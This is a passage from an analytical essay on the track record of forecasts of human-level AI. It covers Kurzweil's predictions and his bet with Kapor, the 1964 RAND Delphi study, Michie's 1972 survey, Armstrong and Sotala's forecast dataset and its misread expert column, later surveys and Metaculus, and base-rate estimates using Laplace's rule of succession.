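Leniency about dates explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score falls from 86% to 78%, which is still 35 points above the first group of volunteers. He was also lenient about dates in some of his "correct" grades. For example, he marked as correct his prediction that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, while conceding that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calls. Part of his evidence was Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010. But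 Armstrong's volunteers could count anything up to the end of 2011, so they were at least as lenient about dates as he was.

How graders divide the text into predictions can considerably change the score. Kurzweil wrote, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and then added that local roads were still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. The passage fails as a single prediction but scores 50% when split in two, because the claim about local roads, which described roads as they already were, counts as a success.

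Dividing a prediction into several statements can also lower a forecaster's score. If four statements depend on the same invention and it doesn't arrive, one mistake counts as four. But this can't explain most of the gap. Even if Armstrong's list were Kurzweil's 147 predictions plus 25 false ones, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the total.

Critics sometimes choose which predictions to grade, and Kurzweil had some reason to object to this. He complained that one commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found that most of the predictions he looked at were wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that advances in computing would keep the economy expanding, which looked especially bad in 2009, during the deepest recession in decades. Reviewers who pick predictions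 because they are striking will probably pick too many failures, since bold claims fail more often. Armstrong avoided this problem by using random lists, and his volunteers still gave Kurzweil about half the score he gave himself.

Most of the gap therefore comes from how people interpret the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He graded this correct, partly because people carried smartphones in their pockets, wore iPods on their sleeves and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and pointed out that many devices contain more than one computer.

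Armstrong's question about profit is a good test of such readings. A manufacturer who believed the clothing prediction in 1999 would have expected computers to be built into clothes, rather than carried in pockets. It might have spent the next ten years developing jackets with built-in computers, and would have lost money.

The volunteers could make mistakes too. Kurzweil wrote that people would use displays built into eyeglasses, and some soldiers and a few hobbyists did. A volunteer who had never seen such glasses might easily have marked this false. People who follow technology less closely than Kurzweil will tend to miss things that exist but are rare, so 43% may be a little harsh.

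Even so, 43% is a respectable score. Most of the predictions were specific claims about technology ten years ahead, and random guessing would have got far fewer right. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil "remains an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The poor self-assessment matters for his open forecast of human-level machines by 2029, because someone else will need to check any claim he makes that it has come true.

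### What has to happen by 2029

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2029 for 27 years, but his wording has changed. In his 1999 book, he predicted that computers in 2029 would routinely pass apparently valid versions of the Turing test, and that people would still argue about whether machines equaled human intelligence in every respect. In 2005, he gave the deadline as "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted by AI Impacts. He kept the date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and said on Science Friday that computing was "right on that track".

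| Version | What a machine must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | Routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, though people still dispute whether it equals a human mind | Arguably met already |
| Bet with Kapor, 2002 | Pass a Turing test with two-hour interviews | Open |
| 2005 book | Pass the Turing test and so show intelligence indistinguishable from a person's | Open, unless five-minute tests are enough |
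| Email to Gary Marcus, 2024 | Perform any cognitive task that an educated human can | Open |
| Version quoted in 2025 | Do everything that any human being can do | Open |

The later versions are much harder to satisfy than the 1999 one, which is to Kurzweil's credit, since forecasters under pressure usually make their predictions easier to satisfy. But in June 2024 he told the *Guardian* that for a few years after 2029, AI might not yet surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. A judge who works from the email to Marcus should ignore this allowance, because it could excuse almost any remaining gap.

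Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is the version of his prediction that leaves the least to interpretation. It was the first bet in the Long Bets scheme run by the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. Kapor's side reads, "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test." The stake is $20,000, and the winner chooses the charity that receives it.

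Kurzweil has not tried to win the bet on weak evidence. He dismissed the 2014 claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test and published a transcript of his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. The tests that language models passed in the mid-2020s were too short to settle the bet, which remains open.

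Kurzweil has already explained how he would defend a near miss. In his film about the singularity, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins the money, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right. If Kapor really thought that machines were centuries away, Kurzweil's would have been much closer. Missing by four years on a 30-year forecast is also a proportionally smaller error than missing by three years on the ten-year supercomputer forecast. But Kurzweil's forecast of the test has a date, so a pass in 2033 would count as "met late" here.

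### Whether machines were already there in 2026

If Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman were right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, Kurzweil's date was about three years too late. The best argument for their view rests on a comparison with real people. No person can prove new theorems, write professional software, translate dozens of languages and answer medical questions, and most people can't do even one of these well. A machine that can do all four is ahead of nearly everyone across a wide range of intellectual work. People also forget things, make mistakes and need others to check their work, so requiring a machine to have no weaknesses sets the standard well above the human level.

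Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 strengthen this argument. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. Players get simple games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored about 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%.

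The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the day of its release in September when connected to the games with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company. The model scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to it as it works.

The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% score is better for judging whether a machine can do what people do in these games, since human players are also allowed to remember what they have tried. But the games are short and self-contained, and each has a definite solution. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

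The strongest evidence on the other side concerns long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as METR's tasks can measure. That is a remarkable result for a machine, but failing half of all two-day assignments would be unacceptable in an employee.

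Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a system has a 95% chance of getting through each hour without a mistake it can't repair, it will finish an eight-hour task 66% of the time and a 40-hour task only 13% of the time. According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the company's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

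Judgment may be a bigger weakness for AI agents than stamina. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models came out within months. Still, deciding what a result means is a large part of educated people's work, and it is much harder to test than skill at games or proofs.

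An employee also learns the job. After six months, a new accountant knows which clients send their papers late and which figures to distrust. A language model normally starts each assignment with only what someone has written down for it. Better notes can make up for some of this lack of experience, as Astra's higher score suggests, but not all of it. People who think AGI has arrived are mostly judging what a system can do when given a task. Their opponents care more about whether it could take over a whole job and get better at it.

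Physical work matters only under some definitions. Machines in 2026 could not repair an unfamiliar boiler, look after a small child or drive a car under all conditions. These failures count decisively against the version quoted in 2025, because many people can do all these things. They don't count against the version in Kurzweil's email, which covers only cognitive tasks, although driving depends as much on perception and judgment as on physical movement.

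There is a good case that machines had reached human level if the standard is matching a typical person on most intellectual tasks done at a computer. Kurzweil's email sets a higher standard, because "any cognitive task" allows no exceptions. If an educated person can run a month-long project alone and a machine can't do so reliably, the forecast is still open.

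## Surveys and collections of forecasts since 1964

Simon, Minsky, Good and Kurzweil all volunteered their forecasts, while most of their colleagues never published one. Surveys are the best way to find out whether the famous forecasters held views typical of their field, because they also reach people who had no plans to name a date. An early and influential survey, the RAND Corporation's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), asked six panels of experts about the next fifty years of science, population, automation, space travel, war and weapons.

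### How the Delphi method works

The Delphi method is a way to collect a group's opinion without putting the group in a room. In a meeting, a persuasive speaker can win people over with a bad argument, and people who have stated a view in public are reluctant to drop it. Gordon and Helmer's panellists answered in writing instead, in four rounds about two months apart. On the science panel the rounds went like this:

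1. The panellists listed inventions and discoveries that they thought the world needed and could achieve within 50 years.
2. They estimated how likely each one was to happen in each of several periods. From these answers Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance.
3. Gordon and Helmer told the panel where it agreed, and asked people with unusual answers for their reasons.
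4. They passed on the reasons and asked for new estimates.

The table shows the forecasts for two of the science panel's items in each of the last three rounds. Each entry gives the median year, followed in brackets by the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
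| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The panel did well on genes. In 2000 French doctors reported that gene therapy had corrected an inherited immune disorder in children. The item on drugs is more worrying, because its median moved 67 years in two rounds although drugs had changed little in that time. Both the wording of the two items and the membership of the panel had changed between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not tell how much of the growing agreement came from better wording. Growing agreement also doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, since people who see the majority's answer may move towards it whether or not it is right.

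Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. A typical panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires in each round.

### What the panels expected of machines

Gordon and Helmer's lists contain no item on human-level machine intelligence. The closest is a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", where comprehending meant only that it could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The automation panel dated 25 developments, which Gordon and Helmer listed by median date, so the order can also be checked as a forecast.

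| Place in the panel's order | Development | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Automatic translation with correct grammar | Common |
| 14 | Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Available, though doctors still make most diagnoses |
| 16 | Widespread robots for housework, refuse collection and sewer inspection | Mostly limited to simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
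| 18 | A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Language models can take such tests, but their scores vary with the test |
| 21 | Automated highways and cars that steer themselves | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| 22 | Newspapers sent to the home electronically and printed there | Overtaken by online newspapers in the 1990s |
| 23 | A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | Small trials with patients, which do not make them more intelligent |

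The panel expected robot servants before a machine that could do well on an IQ test. Instead, language models were answering test questions while no robot could clean an unfamiliar house. Simon had expected this order, although his dates were poor.

Translation is the easiest prediction to grade. The science panel also predicted that "automated language translators" would arrive before reliable weather forecasts, for which the median date was 1975, so half the panel expected translators by about 1975 at the latest. Machines became good at translation only in the 2010s, roughly 40 years late.

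The RAND panel's forecasts were about as optimistic as many of those by AI researchers. But RAND had assembled the panel to discuss automation in general, so its forecasts aren't evidence of what people in AI believed.

### Michie's 67 computer scientists

The first known survey of specialists about human-level machine intelligence dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence gave their views on when there would be computing systems with intelligence "at adult human level". Donald Michie published the results, and in 1973 Oscar Firschein and colleagues printed them more readably in a study of AI's likely effects on society. Muehlhauser takes his figures from that study.

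| Answer | Share | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 | Failed |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Failed |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Open |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Anyone who thinks AGI has already arrived would change "failed" to "met late" and count the most cautious group as right.

*Michie Survey*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports from the same answers that almost all respondents thought human-level systems were more than 20 years away. This conflicts with the figure of 27% who expected them within 20 years. Respondents probably chose from a few fixed answers, with nearly all of the 27% choosing 20 years. If so, they expected human-level machines in about 20 years, and hardly anyone expected them much sooner.

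The fixed answers also make the median imprecise. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a median of 50 years, but respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50, so someone who expected human-level machines in 35 years had to pick one of those. If the views of the 32% who chose 50 years were spread evenly between 20 and 50, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

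On either reading, the computer scientists of 1972 were not especially optimistic. AI Impacts compared the survey with ten others from 2005 onwards and found that its median of 50 years was the third longest of the eleven. Medians of 20 to 40 years were common in the later surveys. *Michie and overoptimism*, which AI Impacts wrote before 2022, noted that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. Since 2022 that is true only of the 42% who gave no final date.

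Michie also asked his respondents whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Simon's forecast of 20 years and Minsky's of a generation put them in roughly the most hopeful quarter of the field in 1972. The field may have been more hopeful in 1960. By 1972 researchers had seen machine translation fail and search programs stall, and some of the 42% may once have agreed with Simon.

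### Who kept quiet in the 1960s

There are only scattered clues to what AI researchers expected before Michie's survey. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss when machines might reach human level. The researchers who wrote them may have been as hopeful as Simon, or they may have had doubts and seen no reason to write about them. Researchers who expect a thinking machine in 20 years have more reason to publicize their view than those who have no idea when it will come.

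At the 1961 panel discussion at MIT, Shannon described a chart by his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician, who had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. The chart ranged from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who believed computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", on the believers' side. Shannon placed John Pierce, the engineer from Bell Laboratories, near the middle.

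At the same event, McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computers was "almost completely false" because it assumed they would stay as they were. When Minsky offered to bet on what a properly programmed IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce, still unconvinced, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce had opened his own talk by saying that he was no expert on computers, but he was an informed outsider. His doubts suggest that not everyone who understood the machines shared the confidence of McCarthy and Minsky, two of the leading people in AI.

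### Ninety-five forecasts in one spreadsheet

The best-known study of public forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), came forty years after Michie's survey. It used a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

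To compare the forecasts, Armstrong had to turn each one into a single year, using rules he explained in *AI timeline prediction data*. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, because they could mean a range or a final date. The rules are reasonable, but they can produce a year that the forecaster never had in mind, such as 2229 for McCarthy's "five to 500 years". The data also include a forecast of 2207 that Armstrong himself made in 2007 and had abandoned by 2012.

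Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor. Research on expert judgment shows that people become good at tasks they repeat often, with quick feedback on their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for a single result. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which is much harder to predict.

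Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They concluded that expert forecasts could not be distinguished from non-expert ones. The 15 forecasts that had already failed also looked much like the rest, which they took as a sign that newer forecasts shared the same faults.

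Predicting human-level AI in about twenty years is convenient for a forecaster, because the date is close enough to make the work seem important and too far off for anyone to check soon. The prediction may also be honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then 50%. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, the forecaster can consistently give a 50% date that is still 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable sets of beliefs look the same after time has passed.

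### The wrong column

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. One of its eight columns on how forecasters had arrived at their dates was headed "expert authority". An entry there appears to mean that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The column was marked for 62 forecasts and not for the other 33, the same numbers that the 2012 study gave for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it.

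As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously doubtful for reasons like these, but that 30 more were doubtful for other reasons, leaving too many doubtful entries for the result to mean much.

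Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they did and counted again, this time with a wider band of 10 to 25 years.

| Group | Forecasts of 10 to 25 years | Forecasts of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers who had chosen to work on AGI were about as hopeful as the futurists, other AI researchers were more cautious, and people outside these groups were the most cautious of all. The numbers are small, and they don't show which group was more accurate. But given these differences, the study can't support the claim, which people still repeat, that experts' dates are the same as everyone else's.

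The correction doesn't remove the cluster, because the cluster doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Of the 95 forecasts in the two original groups combined, 34 (36%) fall between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. Forecasters also still disagree widely after the correction.

### Why failed forecasts look short

The argument from the 15 failed forecasts also suffers from a selection effect, which AI Impacts illustrates with a hypothetical example. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecasts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, human-level AI has not arrived.

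| Forecast made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |

Three of the six failed forecasts were for 10 years and only one was for 30, although people's forecasting habits never changed. Short forecasts fail first, so a collection of failures will contain a disproportionate number of them. If the failed forecasts in a real collection have the same mix of lengths as the whole collection, either later forecasters gave shorter forecasts than earlier ones or the match is a coincidence. The resemblance Armstrong and Sotala noticed is therefore not evidence that old and new forecasts were alike.

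AI Impacts edited MIRI's collection of forecasts and described the result in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, and survey results, each of which had counted as one forecast regardless of how many people took part. It also added forecasts that the original search had missed, bringing the total to 65. Of the forecasts that gave a year by which human-level AI was more likely than not, half gave 2037 or earlier.

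Forecasts from before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, but this is a weak test of long-run change because most of the collection dates from a span of about twenty years. All six forecasts made before 1980 gave fewer than 30 years, the median for the collection. If early forecasters had been no more hopeful than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been 1.6% (0.5⁶).

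This supports the reputation of the early forecasters only. Michie's survey had about ten times as many respondents, and they gave much later dates. Most of the six also made well-known forecasts, so they may be in the collection because they were bold.

### Public statements and private answers

If bold, early forecasts are more likely to be published, people should give later dates in surveys than in forecasts they volunteer. AI Impacts tested this by comparing surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people.

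| People surveyed | Median in the survey | Median in similar people's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel | 2062 | 2051 |
| AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2031 | 2033 |
| People at a 2009 conference on AGI | 2040 | 2033 |
| Technologists surveyed by William Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 |

In three other surveys, the median fell within the range that AI Impacts expected from public statements. Overall, AI Impacts estimated the difference between surveys and public statements at about a decade. This estimate is rough because the groups are small and hard to match, and Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data. The method probably understates the difference, because it records some public statements as later than the speaker's real expectation. For example, someone who thinks human-level AI is likely by 2040 may be asked only about 2060, and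 the answer is recorded as a forecast for 2060.

Surveys have their own selection effects. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* notes that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. Bainbridge's 26 technologists, who mostly worked in other fields, gave the latest date in the table. Hopeful people may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI. Surveying more researchers would not correct either problem.

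### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

According to a popular theory, forecasters choose a date just before they expect to die, early enough for the machines to save them. Kevin Kelly named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and hopes that technology will greatly extend his life, would be 81 in 2029, the date he forecast.

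Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of those forecasts (22%) gave a date within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts tested the theory by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected human-level AI to take. If the theory were true, forecasters who expected to live to 80 would put it about 50 years away at age 30 and about 10 years away at age 70, and the correlation between age and wait would be close to −1. In the edited collection, the correlation was −0.017, practically zero. The theory is therefore wrong as a general rule about forecasters, though some individuals may still be guilty of wishful thinking. A few forecasts of hundreds of years can also hide a weak relationship in such a small sample.

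### A few circles of friends

Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the original collection, gave a further reason to be wary of it in 2016. He sorted the 65 forecasts into those by the earliest AI scientists (5), a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s (18), people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23), and others (29).

These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The last one, 29, should probably be 19, because Muehlhauser also writes that the three named groups supply about 70% of the collection, and 46 out of 65 is 71%. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* still gives 29 in the version now published by Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor. His argument doesn't depend on the correction, since the named groups would still supply 61% of the forecasts if there were 29 others and 75 in total.

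The futurists met on two mailing lists, Extropy Chat and SL4, or knew people who did. Members of the lists discussed the singularity and improving human beings through technology. Yudkowsky took part in Extropy Chat and co-founded the institute that paid for the search. That institute also created the website LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews. The searchers found forecasts by people they knew or read. Muehlhauser thinks searchers from another circle, such as machine learning researchers, might have found a fairly different set.

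Eighteen people who have spent years arguing with each other do not make independent forecasts. If one of them makes a persuasive mistake about the brain's computing power, several others may repeat it, and the resulting cluster of dates will look like independent agreement.

Kruel's interviews included a more varied group of people, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he asked them when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. Among the 20 who gave all three dates, the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. His definition leaves out most human work, so a machine could meet it well before meeting a broader one.

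### Larger surveys since 2012

Later surveys were larger and chose their participants more systematically. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, including some of the most cited AI researchers. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

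Grace and her colleagues have since run the largest series of surveys, the third in 2023. Each time, they wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and asked some about tasks and others about occupations. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
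| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2040 forecast in Müller and Bostrom's survey was for a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person. The 2061 forecast from three or four years later was for a machine that beats every worker at every task for less money. That is much harder to build, so the later date should not be read as growing pessimism.

The wording stayed nearly the same across Grace's surveys, so changes between them are more meaningful. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks barely changed, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The most likely causes are OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and GPT-4 in March 2023. However, Grace and colleagues also invited researchers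 from more conferences in 2023, so the two groups were not quite comparable.

Respondents who had to name the year when the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 50% tended to imply earlier dates than those who had to give the chance by a particular year, such as 20 years ahead. Only about 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey answered it, and, as in every survey of this kind, those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

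In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions about world events. To avoid arguments over the definition of AGI, it asked whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed by a given year. The superforecasters put the chance at about a fifth by 2050, and the AI specialists put it at nearly half. The question is easy to settle while Bostrom is alive, but participants had to forecast his opinion as well as the technology.

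Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, uses a fixed list of tasks. Its main question on general AI is when one system will be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, answer expert questions in many subjects and solve hard programming problems. The assembly task makes this partly a forecast about robotics, which surveys like Kruel's leave out. An easier question about "weakly general" AI doesn't require robotics, and its forecast dates have usually been several years earlier.

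In 2020 the typical Metaculus forecast still put the date for the harder question decades away. That date moved much closer in 2022 and 2023 as language models improved. It has mostly stayed in the early 2030s since then, so the remaining time has shrunk. The forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, by contrast, often seemed to keep human-level AI a fixed twenty years ahead.

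## Whether past failures are a reason to discount new forecasts

Many people who know this history conclude that new forecasts of human-level machine intelligence deserve little weight. Their argument runs:

1. Since the 1950s, able people have confidently predicted human-level machines by particular dates, and the dates have passed without them.
2. Today's forecasts resemble the old ones. The forecasters often work in the field, reason from recent successes or from growth in computing, and choose dates a decade or two away.
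3. A forecast that resembles many failures will probably fail too, so people should discount it.

The argument is stronger if there is also a reason to expect forecasters to do badly. Armstrong and colleagues found one in the psychologist James Shanteau's work on expert judgment. Experts judge better when they have repetition and quick feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI lack, and when they can analyse a problem objectively and break it into parts. Armstrong and colleagues found only one condition that clearly favours people predicting when human-level AI will arrive, which is that some errors are expected. If these conditions have not changed since 1957, today's forecasters have no obvious advantage over Simon.

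### Why every expired forecast has failed

The failure of past forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because until a human-level machine exists, every expired forecast of one must have failed, however good the forecasters were. The same was true of forecasts of a computer chess champion until May 1997. Someone who dismissed those forecasts in 1996 because all the expired ones had failed would also have dismissed Shannon's goal of a computer champion by 2001, which Deep Blue met the following year.

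Suppose a forecaster in 1960 gave human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and other forecasters said the same in 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. By 2020, all six periods had ended without such machines. If 10% was the correct probability each time, the chance of this happening was 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the record would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

| Chance given each time | Chance of six misses if the forecasts were right |
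|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0.006% |

The failures are therefore strong evidence against forecasters who were nearly sure of an early date. If a forecaster had said 80% every decade and those odds were right, the chance of missing six times would be about 1 in 16,000. Simon's prediction for 1980 belongs in this group because he expressed no doubt about it. The failures count much less against Good's "more probable than not", and they do not count against a forecaster who gave 10%.

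This kind of overconfidence persists. In April 2024, Reuters reported Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. That deadline passed five months before Huang and Brockman announced AGI, which is a lower target. Anyone who had discounted Musk's forecast because of the earlier failures would have been right.

The failures also count against a new forecast's reasoning, but only if the failed forecasts used the same reasoning. Simon assumed that methods that worked on small problems would work on large ones, so his failure is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume this today. For forecasts that project the price of computing, the relevant record is Moravec's, which is good on hardware and still unsettled on intelligence.

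Forecasts can show signs of unreliability before their dates arrive. Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* follows the forecast for the easier of Metaculus's two questions on general AI. It began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. In April 2022 it fell sharply again, when Google published results that mostly confirmed what people already suspected. A forecast that moves this much on so little news deserves a wide margin of error.

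### A base rate from seventy years without success

The years without success can also serve as direct evidence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). If human-level machine intelligence has not appeared in N years, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (N + 2) that it will appear in the next year.

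In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applied the rule to AGI, counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as a failure. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. For a longer period, the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together and most of the terms cancel, so the chance of success within m years after N failures is m ÷ (N + 1 + m). For the 16 years to 2036, this gave 16 ÷ 81, or about 20%.

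Anyone who thinks AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026 would count about 70 years without it, starting from about 1956. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1.4% chance that it arrives in 2027 and a 12% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036. The chance doesn't reach 50% until 2097. These estimates depend heavily on when the count starts.

| Count starts in | Failed years by the end of 2026 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
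|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, early in the Industrial Revolution | 226 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2000, when a brain's worth of computing became affordable, on one estimate | 26 | 3.6% | 27% |
| 2012, when large neural networks began to succeed | 14 | 6.3% | 40% |

Counting failures from a later date makes sense if nobody had a real chance of success before then, because those earlier failures reveal little. But Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about whether the computers of 1970 gave anyone a real chance. A forecaster has to take a side in that argument before starting the calculation, which makes it less neutral than it looks.

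Laplace's rule also gives absurd results for the early years. It would have given researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, though nothing about the research has changed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the 50% for the first step makes the rule overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) suggests a modification for problems that involve periods of time.

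Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, based on reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and used 1 in 300 as his central value. In his standard version, a first-year chance of 1 in X falls to 1 in (X + n) after n failed years. So 64 failed years reduce 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to 4%.

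Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research work, or in the computing used for the largest AI systems, as one attempt, instead of counting years. Both were growing quickly, so many attempts would fall between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing. After combining the versions and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

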